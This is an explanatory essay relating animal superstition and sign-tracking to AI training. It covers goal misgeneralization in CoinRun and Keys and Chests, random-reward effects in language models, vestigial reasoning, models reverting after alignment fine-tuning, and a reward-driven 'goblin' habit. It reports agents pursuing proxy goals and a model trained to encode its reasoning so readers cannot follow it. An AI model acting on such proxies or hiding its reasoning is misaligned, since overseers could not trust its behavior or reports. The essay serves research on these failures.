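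Eldridge and colleagues also offer an explanation for why the birds behave alike. Food is available for only a few seconds, so a bird already standing near the feeder gets more of it, sooner. Every bird therefore has the same reason to be there when the food arrives. That could explain why birds return to the wall, but not why they bump it with their breasts, or why four pigeons went there even when doing so canceled their food.

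### Reward at a distance

In 2013 Peter Killeen and Ricardo Pellón offered a broader defense. They argued that a reward strengthens all the behavior since the previous reward, not mainly whatever came immediately before it, though it strengthens earlier acts less. The acts then compete for time. On this view, an animal brings its own tendencies to the experiment, and reward determines how much of each it performs and when. The next meal could therefore strengthen the circling that occurs just after a meal.

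*Adjunctive behavior is not entirely dead, it just changed its name!* (López-Tolsa and Pellón, 2024) lists the evidence, most of which comes from rats that drink too much between meals. The drinking responds to consequences much as lever pressing does. For example, it changes when each lick delays the food, and when licks bring it sooner.

Critics had long objected that rats drink just after food, when the next food is too far off to reward the drinking well. In an experiment from the same group, *Effect of Schedule-Induced Behavior on Responses of Spontaneously Hypertensive and Wistar–Kyoto Rats* (2019), rats pressed a lever and then waited for a pellet. When they could drink both during this wait and after the pellet, they drank only during the wait. They drank after the pellet only on trials without a wait. So drinking is not fixed to the period just after food, which weakens the objection.

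These results show that reward can regulate drinking once it occurs, but not that accidental reward started it. By contrast, Baum (2012), in *Rethinking Reinforcement*, calls the concept of reinforcement "at least incomplete and almost certainly incorrect." He holds that food directly induces activities related to it. As Ingvarsson and Fernandez explain the idea, evolution has shaped these reactions to food, and events that accompany food can come to produce them too.

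### Where the dispute stands

Ingvarsson and Fernandez conclude that the evidence for accidental reinforcement is scant. In one experiment they cite, 20 students had three levers and got rewards that did not depend on how they used them. Only three of the students developed consistent superstitions. Therapists also give people attention or food on a timer to reduce self-injury and other harmful behavior. If accidental reinforcement readily created habits, this treatment should often produce strange new ones, but Ingvarsson and Fernandez know of no study showing that it does. However, researchers in these clinics usually measure only a few kinds of behavior, so they could have missed some. Fernandez is also not a neutral judge of the evidence, having run the experiments with doves and chickens.

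López-Tolsa and Pellón, on the other side, describe the choice between reinforcement and induction as still "quite open to debate." The two camps agree on more than they once did, and hardly anyone now defends the view that a pigeon starts with a more or less random act, which food then strengthens by happening to follow it. They still disagree about whether food only brings out an existing tendency or also strengthens it by following it. Experiments with free food can't easily settle this, because a tendency that food brings out just before the next meal will also be followed by food.

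Pigeons that behave superstitiously may still be able to tell whether they caused an event. In a 1978 experiment by Killeen, a lit key went dark either because the pigeon had pecked it or independently of its pecks, and the bird then chose one of two other keys to indicate which. It was right 80 to 90 percent of the time. Gomes-Ng, Cowie and Elliffe (2023), in *Is superstitious responding a matter of detectability?*, repeated the test with six pigeons and added food and a brief blackout as events to judge. The birds did best when the key went dark and worst after food, even with extra training. They showed no general bias toward reporting that they had caused the event. So a pigeon may well know that its act is useless and do it anyway, although it is most easily confused about whether it caused food to appear.

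For a learning machine, it matters whether a useless act came from accidental credit or was an existing tendency that reward brought out without teaching anything. Accidental credit should produce different habits in learners that start out the same. It can also preserve or magnify an act that is already common, but it does not consistently make a rare act take over. In the model with two acts, if turning starts with a strength of 3 and bobbing with 1, some birds will come to turn more and others less, but the average share of turning stays at three-quarters however many meals they get. If the same rare act grows in learner after learner, as pecking did in Simmelhag's pigeons, accident is a poor explanation. The cause is more likely to lie in what the learners had in common before the first reward, which for language models rewarded at random means their pretraining.

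## Game-playing agents that collect keys and ignore coins

A newly created neural network has no inherited feeding behavior or earlier habits, so anything odd it does after training must come from the training or the network's design. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) trained such networks to play simple video games and then changed the games slightly. The agents still played skillfully but pursued the wrong goal.

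Langosco and colleagues call this goal misgeneralization, a term that the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah proposed, and they presented their results as the first experimental demonstrations of it. An agent misgeneralizes its goal if it keeps its abilities in a new situation but earns little reward because it acts as though it were pursuing a proxy. A proxy is a feature that went with reward in training but is not what the designers wanted the agent to pursue. An agent that gets stuck or runs into enemies has instead lost the ability to play.

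Their formal definition compares two explanations of an agent's path, τ (tau). The first is that the agent is heading for some goal, and p_agent(τ) is the probability of the path averaged over many possible goals. The second is that the agent follows a simple rule for reacting to whatever is in front of it, and p_device(τ) is the probability of the path averaged over many such rules. The agent has misgeneralized if reward is low and p_agent(τ) is larger than p_device(τ).

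Langosco and colleagues tested this method on a 20-by-20 grid, using paths they constructed. It gave a 99.99 percent probability of a goal-directed agent for a path that led straight to the goal's old position, and 7 percent for a mostly random path. The calculation is impractical for video games, so the claim that an agent has the wrong goal in those games depends on watching it play. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) adds that the definition never specifies how low "low reward" has to be.

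### Keys that open nothing

In the game Keys and Chests, an agent collects keys in a maze and uses them to open chests. Each chest uses up one key, and only opening a chest brings a reward. During training, the mazes had twice as many chests as keys. For the test, Langosco and colleagues supplied twice as many keys as chests.

Suppose a training maze has three keys and six chests. Every key opens a chest, so an agent that grabs every key does well. In a test maze with six keys and three chests, three of the keys are useless. The trained agents still went out of their way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest. Sometimes an agent spent the rest of the game trying to reach the pictures of keys in the corner of the screen, which only showed what it was already carrying, while chests remained unopened.

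Collecting spare keys only slightly reduced the agent's return by itself. The discount factor γ was 0.999, so a detour of 50 steps lowered the value of a later chest by only about 5 percent. Chasing the pictures did more harm because the agent lost the remaining chests.

Langosco and colleagues suggest that agents learned to collect keys because this goal offers more frequent successes than opening chests and was correlated with reward in training. The prediction error δ could explain how this happened. The agent needs a key to get reward from a chest, so when it picks one up early in training, the critic's estimate rises, δ is positive, and the actor becomes more likely to pick up keys. No training maze had enough keys to make this a mistake. Langosco and colleagues did not examine the critic in this game, so this explanation is plausible but unproven.

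### A coin at the end of the level

In CoinRun, the agent starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. Touching the coin gives a reward of 10 and ends the level, and nothing else gives a reward. Langosco and colleagues always put the coin at the right-hand end, next to a wall. They trained agents for 200 million steps on 100,000 different levels, so an agent could not succeed by memorizing a few routes.

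Langosco and colleagues then put the coin in random places the agent could reach. The agent generally ignored it and ran on to the end of the level, avoiding the obstacles as skillfully as before. The coin may still have had a slight effect, because the trained agents missed it somewhat less often than the researchers calculated an agent would if the coin were invisible.

Similarly, in a maze game, agents that had always found cheese in the upper right corner kept going there after the cheese had moved. *Goal Misgeneralization*, a website that accompanies a paper by Shah and colleagues, shows the CoinRun failure in videos that it describes as cherry-picked.

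### What the critic had learned

The agents learned by PPO, so Langosco and colleagues could study the actor and the critic separately in CoinRun. They collected 950 images from different stages of levels, with and without a coin in view, and compared the critic's average value estimates. The estimates were much higher at the end of a level than elsewhere. The presence of a coin made no discernible difference at any stage.

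Langosco and colleagues also mapped which parts of an image most affected the critic's estimate. The end wall stood out at least as much as the coin. They concede that, judging by these maps alone, the coin might have mattered somewhat. The comparison of images with and without a coin is stronger evidence that the critic had learned to predict reward from the end of the level.

That prediction was accurate during training because an agent beside the end wall was always about to get the coin, and it became wrong only when the coin moved.

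Langosco and colleagues made the end wall permeable to test whether the actor had learned to seek what the critic valued. If it had, it should have run to the wall and stayed there. The agent reached the wall 114 times, and every time it ran through and kept going right. In a typical run, the critic's estimate peaked at about step 35, when the agent was just to the left of the wall, and the agent then continued into a region that the critic rated lower.

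Langosco and colleagues describe the actor's goal as a "non-robust proxy of a non-robust proxy." The designers wanted the agent to get the coin. The critic assigned high value to the wall, which was beside the coin in every training level, and the actor learned to run right, which always led to the wall in those levels. Moving the coin broke the first correlation, and making the wall permeable broke the second.

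The coin experiment has become a standard example. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) uses it to show that a model can produce the right outputs for the wrong reasons. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes the agent as going to the coin's original location. The agent did so in the ordinary test, but when the wall was permeable, it ran past that location too.

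### How an actor can depart from its critic

Once training is over, a PPO agent can run without its critic. The actor turns each image directly into an action, and no part of the system compares that action with the critic's estimate, so a mismatch between the two can go undetected.

The actor and the critic could also come to differ during training. Running right brought the agent closer to the wall, so the critic's estimates tended to rise along the way. No training level had anything beyond the wall, so an actor that learned "run right" would have behaved just like one that learned "go to the wall," and the prediction errors could not have reinforced one over the other.

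The actor ended up with a different goal from the critic even though the critic strongly influenced its training. PPO judges an action partly by the reward that eventually followed and partly by the critic's estimates of the situations in between. The setting λ (lambda), which was 0.95 here, determines the mixture. The part that relies on no later estimate has a weight of 0.95¹⁹, or about 38 percent, for an action 20 steps before the coin, and 0.95⁹⁹, or less than 1 percent, for an action 100 steps before it. So early in a long level, the actor learned almost entirely from the critic's estimates.

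An actor and a critic also need different information. *Studying the Interplay Between the Actor and Critic Representations in Reinforcement Learning* (Garcin, McInroe and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an agent that inspects parts on an assembly line. The agent only needs to know whether to accept or reject the part in front of it to act well, but it also has to know things like how many parts are left to predict its future reward.

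Garcin and colleagues trained PPO agents on the same family of games that Langosco and colleagues had adapted, some with separate networks for the actor and critic and others with a shared one. Compared with the shared network, the separate critic's network held 35 percent more information about which training level the agent was in, while the separate actor's held 20 percent less. They also found that a better critic doesn't guarantee a better actor, because some methods of improving the critic's predictions could keep the actor from learning the best behavior. The CoinRun actor and critic shared most of their network, so the figures for separate networks don't directly explain why the two disagreed.

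### Does the critic hold the agent's values?

Some writers on AI alignment locate an agent's values in its critic. According to *What Values May an AI Learn?*, an advantage of actor-critic designs that plan with a learned world model is "a clear critic component which determines the goals of the AI." The idea is attractive because a developer could then learn the whole system's goals by studying only the critic, and perhaps correct them there.

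CoinRun shows that the critic of an agent trained with PPO doesn't always predict what the agent will do. A developer who examined only the critic would have had a useful warning that the coin hardly mattered, but would also have expected the agent to stop at the wall, which it never did. Langosco and colleagues point out that an actor could misgeneralize in this way even if its critic had learned the true value of every situation.

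The essay, however, describes a different kind of system, a hypothetical chatbot in which the actor proposes a reply, a separate model predicts how the user will respond, and the critic scores the result before the chatbot sends anything. If the score is low, the actor tries again. A CoinRun agent built like this might have turned back at the wall, because the critic would have scored each further step to the right as a loss. The experiment therefore doesn't refute the essay's claim about systems that consult a critic before they act. Even in those systems, the critic can only choose among the options the actor proposes.

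"Run right" may also not be a goal at all. The agent had no memory and saw one image at a time, and the images beyond the wall were unlike anything in its training. It may have kept running right because that was its response to most images. This would strengthen the case against the critic, since a habit of running right is even further from the critic's valuation of the wall.

### Training on levels where the goals differ

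The simplest remedy was to move the coin occasionally during training. When Langosco and colleagues placed it randomly in 2 percent of the training levels, agents became much more likely to go for it in the test, and more random placement helped further. The 100,000 levels had already varied greatly in layout, but this did not help because running right and getting the coin had always gone together.

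Langosco and colleagues trained agents in a maze with the cheese anywhere in a region at the upper right, and made the region larger in successive experiments. The agents kept using location as a guide until the region was quite large.

*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) explains why rare exceptions may have so little effect. Suppose the coin is worth 1 and is out of place in 1 percent of levels. An agent that ignores the coin and misses it in all of those levels still averages 0.99. If training stops once an agent is within 0.01 of a perfect score, it would stop with this agent still ignoring the coin.

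Abdel Sadek and colleagues propose training agents to minimize regret, which is the gap between the best possible score on a level and the agent's own score. A second program, the adversary, searches for levels where the regret is high and makes the agent practice on them. The agent that ignores the coin has a regret of 1 on every level where the coin is out of place and 0 on the others, so the adversary would choose levels with the coin out of place until the agent learned to get it. They prove that if an agent's worst-case regret is within a small margin of the lowest possible, its score will be within that same margin of the best possible score after any change in the mix of levels.

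They tested the idea in three maze games, varying the share of training levels in which the intended goal and the proxy required different behavior.

| Game | Intended goal and proxy | Share of such levels that ordinary training needed |
|---|---|---|
| Cheese in the Corner | Reach the cheese, or the corner where it usually is | About 10% |
| Cheese on a Dish | Reach the cheese, or the dish it usually sits on | About 1% |
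| Keys and Chests | Open chests, or collect keys | About 10% |

Agents trained with the best regret method learned the intended goal in all three games at every share tested, down to 0.001 percent. Regret training can therefore work with far less than the 2 percent that was enough in CoinRun.

The best method used a program that calculated the highest possible score on each level, which developers usually don't have. A more practical version used the highest score the agent had achieved on that level. In Keys and Chests, this version combined with the most flexible adversary did worse than ordinary training. Chests were scarce in the levels the adversary should have chosen, so the agent rarely achieved a high score there by chance. Its estimated regret was therefore small, and the adversary passed over those levels.

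Regret training also requires levels that separate the goals, and the reward in those levels must be correct. If no training level separates the goals, the method works only if the adversary can create such levels by editing others. Abdel Sadek and colleagues succeeded with that approach too, but a developer still has to allow the right kinds of edits.

### Which proxy an agent learns

Langosco and colleagues also trained an agent to reach a yellow line and then made it choose between a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem in 89 percent of 102 trials, so it had learned more about the color than the shape. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, found that shape usually mattered more in their own mazes. In both studies the reward left open which feature an agent would learn, and details of the images and the network apparently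 determined it.

Brown and Young trained 298 agents, some to seek one object and others to seek two objects in succession, then tested each agent with 276 pairs of objects. For the 108 agents trained without distracting objects, a single score for each object correctly predicted which of two an agent would reach more often in about 90 percent of the pairs not used to calculate the scores. Agents trained on two objects were still somewhat attracted to the first after training had moved on to the second.

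To explain these choices, Brown and Young built a model inspired by Rescorla's work on animal learning. In a simplified version, training adjusts the values of an object's features until they add up to a fixed target, say 2. An agent first learns to seek a red diamond, which gives red and diamond a value of 1 each. It then learns to seek a red cross. Red already contributes 1, so red and cross split the remaining 1 equally, gaining 0.5 each.

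| Training | Red | Diamond | Cross |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red diamond only | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Red diamond, then red cross | 1.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Red cross only | 1 | 0 | 1 |

This closely resembles blocking, with red in place of the light and the cross in place of the added sound. In the table, the agent's earlier learning about red halves what it learns about the cross. The diamond also keeps its value even though it no longer brings reward. The real agents showed both effects. However, Brown and Young trained each agent only once, and a version of their model that ignored the order of training predicted the choices almost as well.

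A language model can go after useless keys without any training on the game. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) had OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B move through mazes described in text. When a locked door blocked the way, it fetched the key and reached the goal every time. When they removed the door, it still picked up the key in 17 percent of runs. About 97 percent of its moves in these mazes were optimal, but 75 percent of the suboptimal moves went toward the key. The model may have learned from ordinary text that keys are worth having, or it may have reacted to the prompt, which explained what keys and doors do. Either cause would differ from the one in Keys and Chests, where the agent learned the habit from reward in the game.

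Reward can also select a behavior that fails elsewhere even when the model already contains a better one. In *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*, Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026) built a small language model with two personas. "Alice" answered questions labeled A and refused those labeled B, while "Bob" did the reverse. They rewarded correct answers to questions labeled A. Accuracy on those questions rose from 40 to 63 percent, but accuracy on the same questions labeled B fell from 40 percent to zero because the model now always answered as Alice. The setup was artificial, but every reward was correct, as in CoinRun.

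### How far the likeness to sign-tracking goes

The keys are the closest counterpart to the lever that sign-tracking rats approach. Both regularly came before reward, and both then attracted the learner even when approaching them brought nothing. But the rats got their food whether or not they touched the lever, while the agent needed a key to open a chest. Collecting keys was useful, but the agent carried it too far, a little like the raccoon that would not let go of its coin. The CoinRun agent looks more like a goal-tracker, since it went to the place where reward had always arrived and ignored a coin in plain view.

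The failures also appeared at different times. Rats approached the lever and pigeons missed their grain under training conditions, so an experimenter could see the behavior develop. The CoinRun agent earned its reward throughout training, and an observer could not have distinguished it from an agent that was after the coin. It failed only when the researchers moved the coin, and it could not correct the mistake because they did not let it learn during the test. Pigeons on the omission schedule could learn from every meal they lost, but some kept pecking.

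## Language models rewarded at random

A language model begins reward training with far more habits than an untrained game-playing network, because it has already been pretrained. Rewards can make some of these habits more common without teaching the model anything new. Researchers have tested this by giving rewards unrelated to whether an answer was right, much as Skinner fed pigeons on a timer regardless of what they did. Others have studied written reasoning that does not affect a model's answer, and fine-tuned models that return to their earlier behavior.

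None of these effects requires a value function. The main random-reward experiments used GRPO, which has none, and when the reward is assigned at random, nothing in the system predicts it.

### Rewards decided by a coin toss

In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a language model that Alibaba specialized for mathematics. Normally, a correct answer earns a reward of 1 and a wrong answer earns 0. They tried several other reward rules and tested the model on MATH-500, a standard set of 500 math problems. Before this training, it solved 49.4 percent of them.

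| What earned the reward | Gain on MATH-500, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| The correct answer | 29.1 |
| The model's own most common answer, right or wrong | 27.1 |
| A particular wrong answer | 24.1 |
| A coin toss | 21.4 |
| Any answer in the required format | 13.8 |

Shao and colleagues rewarded wrong answers by keeping only the training questions on which the model's most common answer was wrong, then rewarding the model for giving that answer. They suggest this helped because many of the wrong answers were close to right, and because the model had to complete a solution and give a readable answer to earn the reward.

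Neither reason applies to the coin toss. The model also improved when the chance of a reward was 70, 30 or even 0.1 percent, and stayed the same only when the chance was zero. GRPO compares each answer with the average of its group, so if most of the rewarded answers happen to be right, most of the penalized ones are right too. A majority of right answers among those rewarded therefore doesn't explain the improvement.

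The effect depended heavily on the model. Llama models from Meta and OLMo models from the Allen Institute for AI generally improved little or got worse with random or wrong rewards. The smaller Qwen models also gained less from random rewards than the larger ones did.

### A habit of writing code

Before the training, 65 percent of Qwen2.5-Math-7B's answers contained Python code. The model could not run the code, so it also wrote the output it predicted. Answers with code were right 60.9 percent of the time, compared with 28 percent for answers without it. Under random rewards, the share of answers with code eventually rose to 95.6 percent.

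If the accuracy of each kind of answer had stayed the same, that shift alone would have raised overall accuracy to about 59 percent, roughly half of the gain. This estimate is rough, because the problems that the model first tried without code may have been harder. Shao and colleagues also changed the habit directly, by making every answer begin with a sentence announcing the use of Python. This raised the model's accuracy from 49.4 to 64.4 percent without any training. The same sentence cut the accuracy of Llama3.1-8B-Instruct from 36.8 to 15.2 percent.

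Habits other than writing code were also useful. In another test, an answer earned a reward only if it matched the chosen wrong answer and contained no Python, and accuracy on MATH-500 rose as much as before. Rewarding answers that avoided obvious repetition also helped the Qwen mathematics models.

The models' growing use of code looks like a behavior they already had becoming more frequent. Accidental reinforcement should have weakened the habit in some runs, but standard GRPO with random rewards improved accuracy consistently. However, a common habit is not always a good one. One version of OLMo wrote code in 98 percent of its answers and was right 21 percent of the time with code and 40 percent without.

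### How noise could favor likely outputs

Shao and colleagues trace the effect of random rewards to a feature of GRPO called clipping. GRPO can update a model several times on the same batch of answers, and clipping limits how much these updates change the model. Once a token's probability has risen or fallen by more than a set limit, which was 20 percent in these experiments, clipping ignores any further push in the same direction.

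Let R be a token's current probability divided by its probability when the model wrote the answer. Random rewards push the token up as often as down, so the pushes cancel on average while R stays between 0.8 and 1.2. Outside that range, clipping blocks only one of the two directions:

| Value of R | Pushes that still count | Average effect on the token |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.8 | Upward only | More likely |
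| 0.8 to 1.2 | Both | None |
| Above 1.2 | Downward only | Less likely |

If a token starts with a probability of 0.02, clipping pushes that probability down, on average, once it passes 0.024. A token that starts at 0.85 would have to pass 1.02, which is impossible, so clipping can only push its probability up. Clipping therefore favors outputs that are already likely, even though the reward carries no information.

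Without clipping, random rewards should work more like accidental reinforcement and favor no behavior on average, as in the model of the pigeon with two acts. Shao and colleagues found roughly this when they turned clipping off. Accuracy did not improve on average, but a few runs reached high scores by chance.

Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, got nearly the opposite result with the same Qwen model. Accuracy often rose without clipping and sometimes fell with it. They found that clipping affected at most 0.2 percent of tokens at any point in training, and calculated that it contributed at least 17 times less than the ordinary updates. That comparison does not rule clipping out, because the ordinary updates average to zero, while a small push in a constant direction can add up over hundreds of steps. The gains in their runs without clipping are stronger evidence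 against it.

A much simpler experiment supports the idea that the update rule has some kind of bias. Oertell, Zhan and colleagues used a task that only required choosing among options, with no language or reasoning. GRPO favored the options that were more likely to begin with, while REINFORCE, an older and simpler method, did not. With language models, they found that random rewards could raise or lower performance considerably.

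### Test questions in the training data

The gains on MATH-500 may partly reflect memorization. In *Reasoning or Memorization?*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) gave Qwen2.5-Math-7B only the first 60 percent of each problem. It reproduced the rest word for word in 54.6 percent of cases and answered 53.6 percent of the problems correctly. The corresponding figures for Llama3.1-8B were 3.8 and 2.4 percent. On a newer set of problems, Qwen's rate of exact completion fell to zero, so its pretraining data very probably included the MATH-500 problems.

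Wu and colleagues then generated new arithmetic problems with 5 or 10 steps and trained the model on them. Correct rewards improved its performance steadily. Random rewards made training unstable and brought no reliable gain, and rewards for wrong answers made performance collapse. Wu and colleagues conclude that random rewards help Qwen retrieve memorized answers. This conclusion is compatible with the clipping explanation, since the tokens of a memorized answer are already very likely. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) proposes a similar explanation, in which the model switches from reasoning to retrieving stored answers.

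The first experiments give some support to this objection. Random rewards raised Qwen's accuracy by 10.2 points on the 2024 edition of AIME, a difficult American mathematics competition. On the 2025 edition, whose questions are newer than the models, rewards other than the correct one changed accuracy by between −0.4 and +4.5 points. Each edition has only 30 questions, so small differences mean little.

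A low starting score also made the gains look larger. When Shao and colleagues put meaningless Latin placeholder text before each MATH-500 question, accuracy rose from 49.4 to 68.8 percent without any training, almost as much as with random rewards. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu compared the scores in several papers, including Shao and colleagues', with official or standardized results and found discrepancies. They argue that a method said to improve reasoning should at least beat better prompting alone.

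In February 2026, Shao and colleagues revised their abstract to say that random rewards can produce large gains that "do not reflect genuine capability improvements." That is a reasonable reading of the Qwen results. It was still unclear whether random rewards could ever help with problems that a model had not memorized.

### Gains on new problems

Chen and colleagues argue that a strong model benefits from random rewards whether or not it has memorized the test. They used random rewards to train a version of Llama that had already been trained on reasoning from DeepSeek's R1. Without clipping, its score on MATH-500 rose from 65.6 to 76.6 percent within 100 steps, before training broke down, and it also improved with clipping. A smaller Qwen mathematics model, which may also have memorized test questions, did not make similar gains. But the Llama result does not rule out memorization, because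 Chen and colleagues report signs of MATH-500 in the training data of both the original Llama and R1.

Their explanation starts from the credit that correct answers lose when rewards are random. If n answers in a group of G are right, the expected loss is:

n(G − n)/G

With 16 answers, the loss is 4 if 8 are right and 1.75 if 14 are right, so a strong model loses less. But the loss is also 1.75 if only 2 are right. More importantly, the formula measures how far random rewards fall short of correct ones. Random rewards give zero average push toward correct answers, however many answers are right, so the formula alone cannot explain why accuracy rises.

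In *Probe with Participation Trophies*, Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026) provide the best evidence that random rewards can raise accuracy without memorized questions. They used newly generated arithmetic word problems and copies of a 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model saved at different points in its training. An early copy learned almost nothing from either correct or random rewards. A copy from the end of pretraining gained an average of 79.5 points from correct rewards but 4.3 from random ones. The next stage, mid-training, used selected, higher-quality text. In a copy saved shortly after mid-training began, random rewards raised accuracy by an average of 26.8 points, from a starting 13.5 percent.

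The runs behind that average differed widely. Four of the eight reached between 59 and 77.5 percent, and they account for the gain. The result also varied across mid-training. Over 12 copies, the average effect of random rewards ranged from a loss of 11.8 points to the gain of 26.8, and only three copies had an average gain of more than 10 points.

Mao and colleagues also trained two copies on exactly the same answers with exactly the same random rewards, in 16 runs each:

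| Source of the answers | Average gain, copy from the end of pretraining | Average gain, copy from early mid-training |
|---|---|---|
| Copy from the end of pretraining | 0.6 points | 4.5 points |
| Copy from early mid-training | 2.9 points | 13.7 points |

The later copy gained more from either set of answers, so something in the model itself, and not only the quality of the rewarded answers, made it more responsive. In the most extreme run, training on answers written by the weaker copy raised the later copy from 13.5 to 80 percent.

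The instructions also mattered. Mao and colleagues replaced the questions in the training prompts with random tokens, leaving no problem to solve. When they kept the instruction to solve a math problem and show the reasoning, the best of 32 runs rose from 20.5 to 68.5 percent on real test problems. When they also removed the instruction, every measurement stayed between 14.5 and 23 percent.

These gains also seem to come from behavior the model already had, since they depend on earlier training and on a prompt that elicits the right kind of behavior. But chance plays a larger part than it would in a simple release of habits, because it seems to determine whether a given run improves on what earlier training provided. Mao and colleagues acknowledge that the model may only have learned a more reliable way to produce answers.

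The review *Checking the Checkers* (2026) considers the dispute over clipping, memory and model strength unresolved because the studies used different prompts, models and clipping settings. Memory is a good explanation for much of Qwen's gain on MATH-500, but not for OLMo's gain on new problems. No one has shown which update mechanism is responsible in both cases.

### Reasoning left over from training

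Reward can also strengthen parts of an output that did not contribute to earning it. Reasoning models write out their reasoning before they answer, and GRPO gives every token in a rewarded output the same credit. Some AI safety researchers use the term "vestigial reasoning" for passages that remain after they have stopped being useful, like the vestigial organs of animals.

Suppose a model learns to decide on loan applications, and the hidden rule is to approve Canadians and deny Americans. It writes eight outputs about one Canadian. Four mention the applicant's steady job, and three of those approve the loan. Of the other four, only one approves it. Each approval earns 1 and each denial earns 0, so the average is 0.5. The four outputs that mention the job have a combined advantage of 3 × 0.5 − 1 × 0.5 = +1, and the other four have −1. Training therefore encourages the model to mention the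 job as well as to approve the loan, although the rule has nothing to do with jobs.

Later, the model learns to respond to nationality directly and approves every Canadian, whatever it writes first. All eight outputs now earn a reward of 1, so each has an advantage of zero. Mentioning the job no longer affects the decision, but the equal rewards do not discourage it. In an informal experiment with a similar loan task, researchers made the trained model answer without writing any reasoning, and its accuracy fell only slightly.

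Of all these results, this comes closest to accidental reinforcement, because training reinforces whatever accompanied the reward. Pigeons showed a similar effect when they kept visiting the place where an invisible sphere had been. But the model's earlier tendencies still affect which behaviors can be reinforced. A model is likely to mention a steady job because people often do so when they discuss loans, and it would rarely produce a strange rule such as approving only people who lose money.

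A length penalty could teach the model to leave out useless passages, but it might also encourage the model to compress its reasoning until it is harder for people to follow.

### Whether odd-looking reasoning does any work

Reasoning models often interrupt themselves with words such as "Wait" or "Actually" and try another approach. *Backtracking is Decorative* tested whether this backtracking is part of how reward training improves their answers, as many researchers have assumed. Removing an internal signal that triggers backtracking cut it by about half but did not change accuracy, in several model families and on both mathematical and other problems.

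In one model, the researchers traced four parts of the mechanism. Three existed before reward training: a sensor, a part that judges whether the reasoning is on a correct path, and a part that produces the interrupting word. Reward training added a gate that combines the first two. So backtracking looks mostly like existing behavior with a new trigger. About half of the backtracking remained in the experiment and may have included the cases that help, so the result does not prove that all backtracking is useless.

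Backtracking appears more useful in models that reason through internal states without writing text. *Emergent Search and Backtracking in Latent Reasoning Models* (2026) counted a model as backtracking when it favored one answer for at least three steps, then settled on another. The models backtracked on 32 percent of questions, and their accuracy was 34 percent higher on those than on the rest. In 72 percent of these cases, the abandoned answer was the wrong option worded most like the question, compared with 25 percent expected by chance.

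That pattern suggests the model was correcting a superficial first choice. But the comparison does not show that backtracking caused the higher accuracy, since the model may have backtracked on questions it was more likely to get right anyway. Removing the signal, as in the other experiment, is a stronger test.

Liu, Williams-King and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing Pathological Chain-of-Thought in Reasoning Models*, offer a way to measure whether written reasoning is needed at all:

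necessity = (ln p − ln q) / −(ln p + ln q)

Here p is the probability of the model's answer after its reasoning, and q is the probability of the same answer when the model has to skip the reasoning. If both are 0.9, the score is 0 and the reasoning was unnecessary. If q falls to 0.1, the score is about 0.91. They tested the measure on three kinds of puzzle where written reasoning clearly helps. A small Qwen model solved these puzzles less than 20 percent of the time without reasoning and more than 90 percent of the time with it.

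Text can also look meaningless and still be necessary for reaching the answer. Liu and colleagues trained a model to write its reasoning in a fixed code that replaced numbers and key words. Rewording such text destroys the information in it. A second measure detects this by having another model paraphrase the reasoning and checking whether the answer becomes less likely. Liu and colleagues created this behavior deliberately, so their work does not show how often it arises in ordinary training.

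### Sliding back toward pretraining

Habits from pretraining can also return after fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller set of examples, often to make a model helpful or harmless. *Language Models Resist Alignment* (2024), by Ji and colleagues, calls this tendency elasticity. When the researchers trained fine-tuned models on other data, the models lost the fine-tuned behavior more readily than what they had learned in pretraining.

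The measure was how well a model could compress different sets of text. A model that predicts a text well can encode it in fewer bits. A token the model assigns a probability of 1/2 takes 1 bit, while one it assigns 1/8 takes 3. If further training makes examples of the fine-tuned behavior harder to compress, the model has moved away from that behavior.

In their theory, the change in compression is inversely related to the size of the dataset. If the pretraining data is 1,000 times larger than the fine-tuning data, the same disturbance changes the model's fit to the fine-tuning data roughly 1,000 times as much as its fit to the pretraining data. In their experiments, the effect grew with model size and the amount of pretraining data.

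The theory depends on an assumption about how probability is distributed over the data, which Ji and colleagues say needs more testing. They did not check the effect systematically throughout pretraining and fine-tuning because of the cost, and they do not know how much training data a model needs before elasticity appears.

The models clearly returned to an older repertoire, but the resemblance to instinctive drift is limited. The Brelands' pigs began rooting while they were still earning food for delivering coins, whereas these models reverted after researchers had begun training them on something else. Losing a small amount of recent training in that situation may be ordinary forgetting. A closer test would be to keep rewarding the fine-tuned behavior and see whether it declines anyway.

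## A reward model that favored goblins

A language model can also pick up an odd habit because the habit earns reward. After OpenAI released GPT-5.1 in November 2025, the word "goblin" became 175 percent more common in ChatGPT's answers, and "gremlin" 52 percent more common. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces this to a reward meant to teach the model a personality.

### From a personality to a habit

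Users could choose a "Nerdy" personality for ChatGPT. A standing instruction told the model to be playful and enthusiastic, and a separate reward encouraged that style during training. OpenAI noticed the connection between this personality and creature words after GPT-5.4, when the words became even more common. Nerdy responses made up only 2.5 percent of all ChatGPT responses but contained 66.7 percent of the mentions of goblins. Mentions of goblins were therefore about 78 times as common per response with the Nerdy personality as without it.

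That figure might only mean that the model was following an instruction to be playful. So OpenAI used Codex, its coding agent, to compare training outputs that mentioned goblins or gremlins with outputs on the same task that did not. In 76.2 percent of the datasets, the Nerdy reward tended to give higher scores to the outputs that mentioned the creatures.

The habit also spread to answers that the Nerdy reward never scored. As creature words became more common with the Nerdy instruction, they also became more common without it, by nearly the same proportion. For example, if mentions tripled from 2 to 6 percent of answers with the instruction, they might have tripled from 0.02 to 0.06 percent without it. OpenAI concludes that what the model learned in one setting transferred to others.

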